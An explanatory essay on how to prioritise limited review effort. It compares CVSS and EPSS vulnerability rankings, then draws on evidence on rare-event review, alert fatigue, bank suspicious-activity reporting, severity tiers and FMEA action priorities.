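| CVSS 7 or more and EPSS above 0.5% | 36 | 21 | 1.7 |
| CVSS 9 or more and EPSS above 0.5% | 19 | 8 | 2.4 |
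| CVSS 9 or more, or EPSS above 0.5% | 2,739 | 84 | 33 |
| CVSS 10, or EPSS above 0.5% | 175 | 35 | 5 |

A team that picked flaws at random would find one exploited flaw in every 204. Selecting every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more, a common policy, finds exploited flaws at only about twice that rate and means reviewing 43% of all flaws. A team with time to review a few hundred would do much better with EPSS. The 309 flaws with EPSS scores above 0.1% include 41 exploited ones, whereas the 132 with the maximum CVSS score include only seven.

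EPSS loses its advantage further down the list. A CVSS threshold of 9 selects 2,714 flaws, of which 64 were exploited, while an EPSS threshold of 0.05% selects 3,740, of which 62 were exploited. CVSS therefore finds slightly more exploited flaws with about a quarter fewer flaws to review. Lowering the EPSS threshold from 0.1% to 0.05% adds 3,431 flaws, and only 21 of those, or one in 163, were exploited, which is hardly better than chance. Lowering the CVSS threshold from 10 to 9 adds 2,582 flaws, of which one in 45 was exploited. EPSS was very good at identifying a small group of dangerous flaws, but it gave 94 of the 156 exploited flaws a probability of 0.05% or less.

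How far down the list a team should go depends on the cost of missing an exploited flaw. Lowering the CVSS threshold from 9 to 7 adds 10,818 flaws and finds 66 more exploited ones, or 164 extra fixes for each. This is worthwhile only if missing an exploited flaw costs more than 164 fixes. Pinto's main performance measure, the F2 score, in effect gives a missed flaw the weight of four needless fixes, and the best rule by that measure is to fix flaws with an EPSS score above 0.1%. A bank that expects a break-in to cost it millions would presumably give a missed flaw much more weight than that.

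Accepting flaws with either a high severity or a high probability worked better than requiring both. Of the 44 flaws with an EPSS probability above 0.5%, requiring a CVSS score of at least 7 removed eight, and attackers exploited seven of those. Adding the high-EPSS flaws to those with a CVSS score of 9 or more meant only 25 extra flaws, and 20 of them were exploited.

The benefit of adding CVSS to EPSS is less obvious, because it finds exploited flaws at about the same rate as lowering the EPSS threshold. Starting from the 44 high-EPSS flaws, a team that adds every flaw with a CVSS score of 10 checks 131 more and finds seven exploited ones, or one in 19. If it lowers the EPSS threshold to 0.1% instead, it checks 265 more and finds 13, or one in 20.

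Timing complicates these results. Pinto used each flaw's first EPSS score to keep later events from influencing the forecast, so the forecasts were based on little evidence. Forty of the 156 flaws were on CISA's list before they had an EPSS score. A team that followed FIRST's advice would have fixed those because they were on the list, without needing a forecast.

The early listings may also have made EPSS look more accurate than it was, because the model used CISA's list as an input. Some of the 41 exploited flaws above 0.1% may have scored highly because CISA had already listed them. On the other hand, Pinto took the CVSS scores from the database as it stood in April 2026, so analysts could have revised some of them with hindsight. Pinto also left out 7,778 flaws that the database had not finished analysing, which a real team would still have had to handle.

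### Why the developers report a larger advantage

The developers of EPSS have consistently reported a bigger gap. In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues found that fixing critical flaws with version 3 could take one-eighth of the work needed under a comparable CVSS strategy. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, which now trains the model and sells support for it, reports a similar result for the version released in March 2025. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more required work on 50.7% of flaws and covered 74.6% of those that attackers tried to exploit in the following 30 days. EPSS reached about the same coverage with 6% of flaws.

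The current version of EPSS, version 5, was released on 15 June 2026 and performs better than version 4. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports scores of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The announcement does not repeat the comparison with CVSS at equal coverage, so the size of EPSS's advantage may have changed.

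The age of the flaws probably explains much of the difference from Pinto's results. The developers test EPSS on flaws of all ages, including many that attackers have used for years and for which attack code is easy to find. In *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, Parla (2024) looked at 90 flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more that CISA listed between March 2023 and July 2024. Before CISA listed them, all but two of the flaws from 2022 or earlier had a high EPSS probability, while 42 of the 57 newer ones had consistently low probabilities.

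The definition of exploitation matters too. The developers count attempts that their sensors detect, which is what they trained the model to predict. CISA's list is much shorter, and sensors may not detect the attacks that lead to a listing.

Two other results are weaker evidence against EPSS than they seem, because they rest on demanding thresholds. Parla found that more than two thirds of 250 flaws had a probability below 36% just before CISA listed them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that fewer than 20% of listed flaws had ever had a probability above 50% beforehand, and that 22.4% had no EPSS score before they were known to be exploited. Missing scores are a limitation, but the low probabilities matter less because a team working through a queue cares about a flaw's position. In Pinto's data, a flaw with a probability of 2% would have been among the first 26.

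Thresholds also don't carry over from one version to the next. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS*, the amount of work a given threshold creates changed between versions 3 and 4, largely because the developers added malware data. Most of Pinto's first scores must date from the time of version 3, so a team using version 5 shouldn't simply copy the 0.1% threshold.

### The same number of flaws for each score

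Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, avoided several of these problems. They reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after each flaw's publication and removed any flaw that CISA had already listed. They then selected the top 5% of the remaining flaws by each score and counted how many in each group CISA listed in the following 180 days. All the EPSS scores came from version 4.

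| Flaws published | Selected by each score | Later listed as exploited | Found by CVSS | Found by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

EPSS did far better than CVSS in 2025 and slightly worse in early 2026. The 2026 result is based on 11 exploited flaws and depends on how ties were broken. CVSS has only 101 possible scores, and in the 2026 group 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 589 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the flaws published earliest. Other choices would have given CVSS between one and five exploited flaws, and a random choice would have given it 2.6 on average. In the 2025 group, tie-breaking decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places, but even the best possible choice would have found only nine exploited flaws, while EPSS found 16.

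Teams that rank by CVSS often unintentionally rank by something else. In early 2026, every flaw with a tied score that made the list was published in the first half of the quarter, so publication date decided most of the selection.

The two scores also selected very different flaws. In 2025 their lists had only 268 flaws in common, and 21 of the 40 exploited flaws were on neither. A flaw's place on the lists can also change within weeks. Seven days after it was published on 19 December 2025, one flaw had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, which put it on both lists. By day 30, NVD had supplied its own, lower CVSS score of 8.8, which took the flaw off the CVSS list, while the EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. In March, CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

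But by the end of the 30-day wait, CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws, more than twice as many as it listed in the following 180 days. It listed 70 of those 92 within a week. For most of the exploited flaws in this group, checking CISA's list promptly would have helped more than any ranking made at the end of the first month.

### Counting attacks instead of harm

These studies count exploited flaws without weighting them by the harm they did. A flaw that attackers tried once without success can count as much as one that shut down a thousand companies. The tests therefore favour whichever score better predicts exploitation, which EPSS, unlike CVSS, is designed to do. They don't compare ranking by expected loss with ranking by worst-case loss.

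In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 results, 14 exploited flaws were only on the EPSS list, three were only on the CVSS list, and two were on both. If the three did on average more than 4.7 times as much harm as the 14, fixing the flaws on the CVSS list would have prevented more harm, even though it contained fewer exploited flaws. A ratio that large is quite possible, since the most severe flaws could well do the most damage, but no one measured it in these studies.

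The tests also cannot settle how to treat very rare disasters, because these would probably not appear among 40 exploited flaws in one group and 11 in the other.

Attackers may also respond to the scores. Wixey reports that the developers of EPSS expect some attackers to favour low-scoring flaws because defenders will neglect them, and others to manipulate the model with fake social media posts or code repositories. Published attack tools have a large influence on the scores. Parla describes how the EPSS probability for Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, fell by more than 30 percentage points when an attack module disappeared from a public toolkit, then recovered when the module returned about 25 days later, although the flaw itself had not changed. This happened under version 2 of EPSS, and later versions may be less sensitive.

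### The US database stops analysing every flaw

On 15 April 2026, after more than two years of backlog, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw in the national database. It now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

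NIST moved its backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organisation that reported a flaw had already supplied one. Users can still email NIST to request a review of a particular flaw.

The new rule considers whether a flaw is in CISA's catalogue, which is evidence of how likely an attack is. It also considers whether the affected software is critical or used by the federal government, which roughly indicates how much harm an attack could do. It uses neither CVSS nor EPSS. NIST considers other flaws less likely to threaten many systems at once. Analysts can apply the rule before they have analysed a flaw, so they can use it to decide which flaws to score.

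Teams that rank by CVSS already depended heavily on scores from vendors and other outside organisations, and they now depend on them more. In the 2025 group of flaws that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied, these organisations had scored 62.8% and NVD 19.6%. Without the outside scores, the CVSS list would have included one exploited flaw instead of five. Vendors know their own products best, but they may have reasons to play down flaws in them.

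The change could also reverse how missing information affects a flaw's rank. Under NVD's worst-case policy, a flaw with no details received a 10.0 and went to the top of a CVSS ranking. A flaw that nobody scores has no rank, and many teams will probably leave it until last, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did in their test. In their 2025 group, 17.6% of flaws still had no usable CVSS score after 30 days, but all of them had an EPSS score.

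Reports of new flaws are still increasing, and NIST received nearly a third more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. In February, FIRST forecast about 50,000 new flaws for the year, while Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected 70,135, up from 48,171 in 2025. Martinuz and Ceravolo's data include 16,255 flaws published in the first quarter, a rate of about 65,000 a year.

It is less certain how much of this growth comes from AI. NIST gave no cause for the surge in its statement. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference in April that new discovery tools based on large language models were largely responsible for growth in product identifiers, the standard names the database uses for affected software. That is a narrower claim than saying that AI caused the rise in reported flaws. However, Infosecurity Magazine notes that the forecasts for 2026 did not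 account for newly announced models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were billed as able to find and fix flaws on their own. In June, Empirical Security wrote of an "AI-accelerated tsunami" of vulnerabilities and said that Anthropic had recommended EPSS to help teams prepare for it.

As reports increase, a team with fixed capacity must be more selective. A team that can handle 2,000 flaws a year could have covered 4.2% of those published in 2025, but would cover only 2.9% of the number Gamblin forecasts for 2026. In Pinto's data, EPSS had its clearest advantage over CVSS when teams could check only a small share of flaws. But a surge of new reports also brings more flaws with little history, for which EPSS has the least evidence.

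## How review effort is overspent on rare events

A team *overspends* on rare, grave cases when the last hour it spends on them prevents less loss than the same hour would have prevented on other cases. The comparison should use the costs the team's managers actually believe in. If they would give up 50,000 to avoid a direct loss of 10,000, the comparison should count that loss as 50,000.

### A test from review records

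To test whether it spends too much review time on rare events, a team needs to know how long each review took, how high the case ranked and how much loss the review prevented. It also has to review a sample of the cases it normally skips, for comparison.

Suppose a team spends 2,000 hours a year reviewing grave cases and catches 50 errors that would each have caused a loss of 1,000 units, saving 25 units an hour. It also spends 100 hours on a sample of the ordinary cases it skips and catches 30 errors that would each have caused a loss of 60 units, saving 18 units an hour. Although the grave cases save more per hour on average, ordinary cases look like a better use of the last 500 hours, which went to the lowest-ranked grave cases and caught only two errors, saving 4 units an hour. Even if the team was unlucky and could normally expect to catch seven, those hours would save only 14 units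 each. The grave cases would be the better use of those hours if the team counted a loss of 1,000 as five times its size, because the two errors caught would then be worth 20 units an hour.

When a harm is very rare, reviews may find nothing. If 1,660 reviews of type D cases in a row find nothing, the team can be 95% confident that such reviews catch a loss less than 0.18% of the time. At 10,000 units per loss, a D review is then worth at most 18 units, which is what a C review is worth. After only 500 clean reviews, a D review could still be worth as much as 60 units, so the team can't tell whether it is worth more than a C review.

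A year without disasters is much weaker evidence. If 1,000 D cases go through without review, there is a 90% chance that none of them goes wrong, so a team that checked them all and a team that ignored them would probably have the same clean record. The records should show any disasters that reviews stopped, but not attempts that a strategic adversary never made because the reviews deterred them. To test for deterrence, the team could halve its checks in a few randomly chosen branches and audit those branches afterwards.

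Checking some low-ranked cases is useful in itself. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food-aid payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if reviewers checked only flagged cases, and 25 did if they also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged all of those errors, the figures were 21 and 27.

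### Inflated worst cases

People exaggerate how bad a case could get when doing so moves it up the queue. Since October 2018, the US has ranked adults waiting for a donor heart in six levels of urgency. A hospital whose patient doesn't meet the criteria for a level can ask a regional board for an exception. According to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, about 30% to 40% of listings now involve exceptions, and the boards approve more than 95% of requests. But patients with exceptions are less likely to die while waiting than patients who met the criteria, which suggests many were less urgent than their hospitals argued.

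Doctors can also raise a patient's priority by using more intensive treatment, since the ranking uses treatment as a sign of how ill the patient is. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, an ethics paper from the US transplant network, reports that many in the field think unnecessary escalation is widespread. Some doctors may feel compelled to do it because others do. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that the share of high-urgency heart candidates on a balloon pump, a device that supports a failing heart, rose from 12% to 42% after the 2018 change. Some of the increase may reflect real need, because the later patients were also somewhat sicker by other measures.

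Liver transplants provide a cleaner test. Until March 2002, putting a patient in intensive care moved them up the waiting list for a liver. Snyder found in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* that when this rule ended, the use of intensive care fell most in areas with several transplant centres. It is hard to see why rival centres would have mattered if doctors had been responding only to medical need.

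Exaggeration can distort either ranking, but people can use records to detect it sooner when the harm is common. If someone claims that C cases lose 2,000 each, the records will disprove it within days, because nine in ten C cases go wrong and lose 20. A claim that a D case could lose 50,000 may go unchallenged for decades. If enough people make such claims, cases also start to tie on their worst-case scores.

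Fear of blame also leads to too much review of rare events. An employee who passes a case that later ends badly may have to explain that decision, but hardly anyone has to explain an unnecessary referral.

### Frightening outcomes

Assessors with nothing to gain can also give rare harms too much weight. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a risk triggers strong emotions, people tend to ignore how unlikely it is. When researchers vividly described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, people offered to pay about as much to remove a small risk as one ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one.

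Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser also asked law students at Harvard and Chicago what they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. The students chose from a list of amounts that began with $0 and $25, according to Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011). They offered about four times as much when given an emotional description of the disease, although the risk was the same, according to Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011).

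In a review queue, an assessor who treats a frightening 1 in 10,000 chance like a 1 in 1,000 chance would estimate D's expected severity as 10 instead of 1, the same as A's. However, people who would pay the same to remove two risks of different sizes may be paying too much for the small one or too little for the large one. Their answers were also hypothetical, and the list of amounts could have inflated them, since even $25 to remove a one-in-a-million risk implies $25 million per cancer avoided. Reviewers who work with probabilities every day might do better, but these experiments did not test them.

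### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

Ranking by worst case can give reviewers long runs of harmless cases, and people who rarely see harmful cases tend to miss a larger share of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes their visual search task, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers catch 70% of harmful cases instead of 93%, each hour of review prevents about a quarter less loss.

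*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations) before reporting one, but they were about as good at telling targets from other items as when targets were more common. They therefore missed more targets but usually raised fewer false alarms.

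Some of this shift is reasonable. An ambiguous shadow is less likely to be a weapon when 1% of bags contain one than when 50% do, so an ideal reviewer would also demand more evidence. The extra misses are a mistake only if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm. By the usual threshold formula, a reviewer who faces 1% prevalence and considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should demand the same amount of evidence as one who faces 50% prevalence and considers the two errors equally bad.

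The effect doesn't appear in every study. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they describe studies of road hazards, face matching and cancerous blood cells in which it disappeared without such feedback. Many reviewers don't find out immediately whether they were right, so the laboratory figures may be too high for them. Early experiments with radiologists had mixed results. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

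Real screeners do miss many targets, though. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, because some targets are hard to see. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in its 60-person experiment to lapses of attention.

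Attempts to help people detect rare targets have had limited success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down, and only one increased detection. That remedy was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also raised false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planting known test cases also helps, but mainly with the kind of target planted.

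Adding reviewers can even increase the share of cases missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not where individuals missed more than half of the rare cases. For example, if five independent reviewers each miss 30% of harmful cases, a majority vote misses 16%, but if each misses 60%, the vote misses 68%.

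People who check AI outputs also miss errors, though there is little evidence on how rarity affects this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. When they missed these defects, they were often highly confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. AI reviewers may have a related weakness, since the ones Lijo tested looked up more figures when told that errors were more common.

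### Warnings that people dismiss

When most warnings are false, people may stop reading them. Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs could interact, and doctors can override the warning. In one hospital, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 such warnings, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Override rates across health systems ranged from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%, according to the review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*.

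A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring useful warnings. The same review describes a medical centre whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Doctors there would have a 92% override rate if they overrode only the insignificant alerts and made no mistakes, but also if they overrode 92% of alerts at random and so dismissed 92% of the important ones. A hospital can tell these cases apart only by checking whether doctors overrode the important alerts.

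*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding false alerts can become a habit that extends to true ones. The evidence for this is suggestive. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the nurses rated their own vigilance at a single point in time, and nurses on busier wards could both receive more alerts and be more tired. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found more overrides with each additional alert, but suggests that repeat prescriptions may explain this. A doctor has good reason to dismiss a warning about a drug the patient already takes without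 trouble.

### Banks that report too much

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks report money laundering when they can be fined for missed cases but not for false alarms. A bank decides whether to pay to monitor a transfer and, if it does, gets an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is criminal. It then decides whether to report it. Investigators see only whether there is a report, so they can't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. They decide how hard to investigate, and if they uncover laundering that the bank didn't report, the government fines the bank.

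As an invented example of the model, suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's monitoring is right 80% of the time. The bank finds 260 transfers suspicious and reports them. Of these, 80 (31%) are laundering, compared with 20 (2.7%) of the other 740. Investigators put more effort into likelier cases. If their chance of uncovering the truth is twice the probability of laundering, it is 62% for a reported transfer and 5.4% for an unreported one, and they prosecute about 50 of the 100 launderers.

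If the bank doesn't report a transfer that it doesn't find suspicious, the probability of a fine is 2.7% × 5.4%, or about 0.15%. If a report costs $100, reporting the transfer is cheaper on average once the fine exceeds about $68,000. The bank then reports all 1,000 transfers, so its reports no longer show which ones it found suspicious.

| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Launderers prosecuted (of 100) |
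|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 20 |
| About $29,000 to $68,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 260 | 50 |
| More than $68,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 20 |

The $29,000 fine is the smallest that makes monitoring worthwhile for the bank if monitoring also costs it $100 per transfer. With fines above $68,000, investigators do no better than they would with no reports, and the bank has also paid for monitoring and paperwork.

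In this model, fines should be lower when laundering is more harmful. If the harm rises by 50%, investigators work 50% harder, the bank is more likely to be caught, and the upper limit on the fine falls from $68,000 to about $46,000. A fine of $60,000, which worked before, would now lead the bank to report everything. Takáts recommends lower fines or a fee for each report, because each report makes the others less informative and the bank doesn't bear that loss.

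His evidence comes from the United States, where fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and about 45,000 a year afterwards, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. These figures fit the model, but a few annual totals can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after September 2001.

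Italian data support the model less well. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not just low-quality ones. This result fits the model if Italian banks were still reporting too little, but that flexibility makes the model hard to refute.

American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that year. Only 11.7% of the investigations opened by the IRS's criminal division began with a report from FinCEN's files, but 88.6% had at least one on file about the main suspect. Investigators evidently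 use many reports as an archive to search once they have a suspect's name. Takáts's model leaves out this use, and extra reports do much less harm in an archive than in a queue that people have to read.

The rules are moving in the direction Takáts recommended. Under guidance from October 2025, banks need not document a decision not to file a report (NCUA, 2025). The Treasury said it wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN, 2025). In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader overhaul of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Under a similar Federal Reserve proposal from July, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

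Large fines continue for wilful violations, including $125 million for UBS Financial Services in August. This combination makes sense in the model because it lowers the penalty for an honest miss while still giving banks a reason to monitor. Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that others see a risk of weaker supervision. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October.

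### The smoke detector principle

A high rate of false alarms can still be sensible. Nesse (2018) uses this idea in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why panic, pain and vomiting so often occur without real danger. By his formula, a response that gives complete protection is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of responding divided by the cost of the harm. The threshold for a worthwhile review is the same.

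In Nesse's example, someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away burns 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to burning 10,000, so it makes sense to run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse's conclusion that 99% of such responses will be false alarms is true only if every noise is right at the threshold. If noises with a 1%, 10% and 50% chance of a lion are equally common, about 80% of the responses will be false alarms.

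The formula assumes that each response costs the same however many others there are. This is roughly true of a household smoke detector, but not of alarms that compete for the same reviewers. Suppose checking a D case costs 1 unit when a reviewer has nothing else to do. The check then breaks even at a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is D's probability. If C cases are waiting, the same check costs the 18 units that reviewing one of them would have prevented, so the break-even probability rises to 18 in 10,000. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* makes a similar correction in biology, extending the standard model of when animals should flee to include the energy reserves that fleeing uses up.

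Besides lengthening the wait for real cases, additional alarms can make each alarm less effective. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which doctors' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert in a visit. If that decline applied to every alert in the visit, doctors would accept 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as many alerts when shown two as when shown one. The figure would be 1.47 times for three alerts, 1.2 times for five and 0.4 times for ten. A hospital that added alerts one at a time, each justified by Nesse's formula, could end up with doctors who act on fewer warnings than when it had only one alert.

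## Rules that combine the two rankings

If twenty of the forty cases can be reviewed, ranking them by expected severity leaves a real chance of a very large loss, while ranking them by worst case prevents less than a fifth of the expected loss. Reviewing all the A and B cases instead removes nearly all the risk of such a loss and still prevents most of the expected loss.

| Reviews of A, B, C and D | Expected loss prevented | Chance of a loss of 1,000 or more |
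|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 10, 0 (expected order) | 480 | 9.7% |
| 5, 10, 5, 0 | 440 | 5.0% |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 (mixed order) | 400 | 0.1% |
| 10, 5, 0, 5 | 255 | 0.05% |
| 10, 0, 0, 10 (worst-case order) | 110 | 0 |

On a graph with expected loss prevented on the horizontal axis and the chance of a large loss on the vertical axis, the expected order is at the top right. Moving left, the curve falls steeply to the mixed order, then runs almost flat to the worst-case order. On the steep part, each A case that replaces a C case reduces the expected loss prevented by 8 units and the chance of a large loss by almost one percentage point. On the flat part, each D case that replaces a B case reduces them by 29 units and 0.01 points. At that rate, lowering the chance by a full point would reduce the expected loss prevented by 2,900 units, compared with about 8 on the steep part.

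The mixed order is easy to find with four types and known probabilities, but reviewers with a real queue need a rule that approximates it.

### Severity tiers

One rule sorts cases into tiers by worst-case severity, then ranks them by expected severity within each tier. If the top tier contains every case that could cause a loss of 1,000 or more, the order is A, D, B, C. With ten reviews, this order prevents 100 units of loss, compared with 10 for the pure worst-case order. With twenty, it does no better than the worst-case order, because all the reviews go to the top tier and none are left for B.

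With tiers, a small difference in worst-case loss can also decide the ranking if it crosses a boundary. If one tier starts at 1,000, a case with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 ranks above one with a 90% chance of losing 999, although their expected severities are 10 and 899.

Adding a minimum probability makes the top tier less crowded. If the top tier requires at least a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 or more, D drops out of it and the order becomes A, B, C, D, which is the mixed order. But the result depends on the cut-off, as it does with a reasonable worst case. Requiring both severity and probability can also exclude too much, as it did when software teams required high scores on both CVSS and EPSS.

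The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, has used tiers to decide which accidents and near misses to investigate in full. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix* combines four levels of severity with four of probability to give a score from 1 to 3.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
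| Frequent (several times a year) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional (several times in 1 to 2 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon (sometime in 2 to 5 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote (sometime in 5 to 30 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2*, a guide to investigating medical accidents, reprints the matrix from the VA's 2008 handbook. For a near miss, assessors rate a reasonable worst case instead of what happened. In one example, a patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, hip and shoulder, but X-rays show no fractures. The actual harm is minor, but experience with similar falls suggests this one could have been fatal, so the assessor rates it catastrophic. The case scores 3 and gets a full review, for which the guide recommends a team of four to six people.

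The assessor in this example also rates the probability of a catastrophic outcome as "occasional", but any other rating would have given the same score. Probability affects the score only for major and moderate events, and only when they are rated "frequent". The National Patient Safety Foundation regards this as an advantage because the probability rating is usually the most subjective part of the assessment. The drawback is that a catastrophe expected three times a year scores the same as one expected once in thirty years, although the first is ninety times as frequent.

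Near misses are also 10 to 300 times as common as the accidents they could have become, so a hospital may not have enough staff to investigate each one in full. The guide suggests reviewing common types, such as falls and medication errors, in groups every three or six months. The VA's inspector general (VA OIG) reports that a directive replaced the 2011 edition of the handbook in March 2023, so the VA may no longer use the matrix in this form.

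### From a product to a table

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to find out how a product or process could fail and decide which risks to reduce. They rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often its cause occurs and how hard it is to detect. Traditionally, they multiplied the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" and addressed the failures with the highest numbers first.

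In 2019, the American car industry group AIAG and its German counterpart VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a table that gives each failure an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Both AIAG (2019) and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) describe the table as a replacement for the number, not an optional addition to it.

*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares two failures with the same risk priority number. One could kill someone but is easy to detect, and is rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection. The other would hardly be noticed by customers but is very hard to detect, and is rated 2, 6 and 10.

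| Failure | Old method | New table |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, easy to detect | 10 × 6 × 2 = 120 | High |
| Barely noticeable, hard to detect | 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 | Low |

The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, but it is not a worst-case ranking. A failure with a severity of 10 has a low priority if its occurrence rating is 1, however hard it is to detect, and engineers need not act on low priorities. Quality Digest (2020) notes that the old approach already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the product of the three ratings. The new table is therefore less strict about the rarest catastrophes than the method it replaced. A type D case would probably have a low priority in this table but the top score in the VA matrix.

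Barsalou also compared the methods on 10,000 random combinations of ratings. Of these, 5,141 had a product of at least 100, a threshold some engineers use, and 3,199 had a high action priority. Acting only on high priorities would therefore take 38% less work. Most of this saving comes from a stricter cut-off, because acting on medium priorities too would take about as much work as using the product. But the table also changes which failures come first. Of the high-priority combinations, 249 had a product below 100, while 625 of the low-priority ones had a product of 100 or more. Real ratings are not random, so the proportions will differ in practice. Engineers who can't deal with every high-priority failure also need another way to rank them.

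### A reserved share of reviews

A team can instead reserve some of its reviews for grave cases and assign the rest by expected severity. If it reserves five of its twenty reviews for type A, it prevents 440 units and leaves a 5.0% chance of a large loss.

How the team fills the reserved places can matter more than how many it reserves. If it reserves ten places for grave cases and fills them by worst-case severity, all ten go to type D. The team then prevents 310 units, 170 fewer than under the expected order, and still faces a 9.6% chance of a large loss. If it fills them by expected severity, they go to type A, which gives the mixed order.

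Unlike a top tier, a reserved share can't fill the whole queue. But grave cases don't arrive at a steady rate, so reserved places go unused on quiet days unless the team releases them, and there are too few places when many grave cases arrive on the same day.

OpenAI has a separate team for one kind of grave case, so these conversations don't have to wait behind minor ones. According to *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small group of trained reviewers, who can ban accounts. The company may also refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. *Our commitment to community safety* adds that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and that a threat can be credible even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time.

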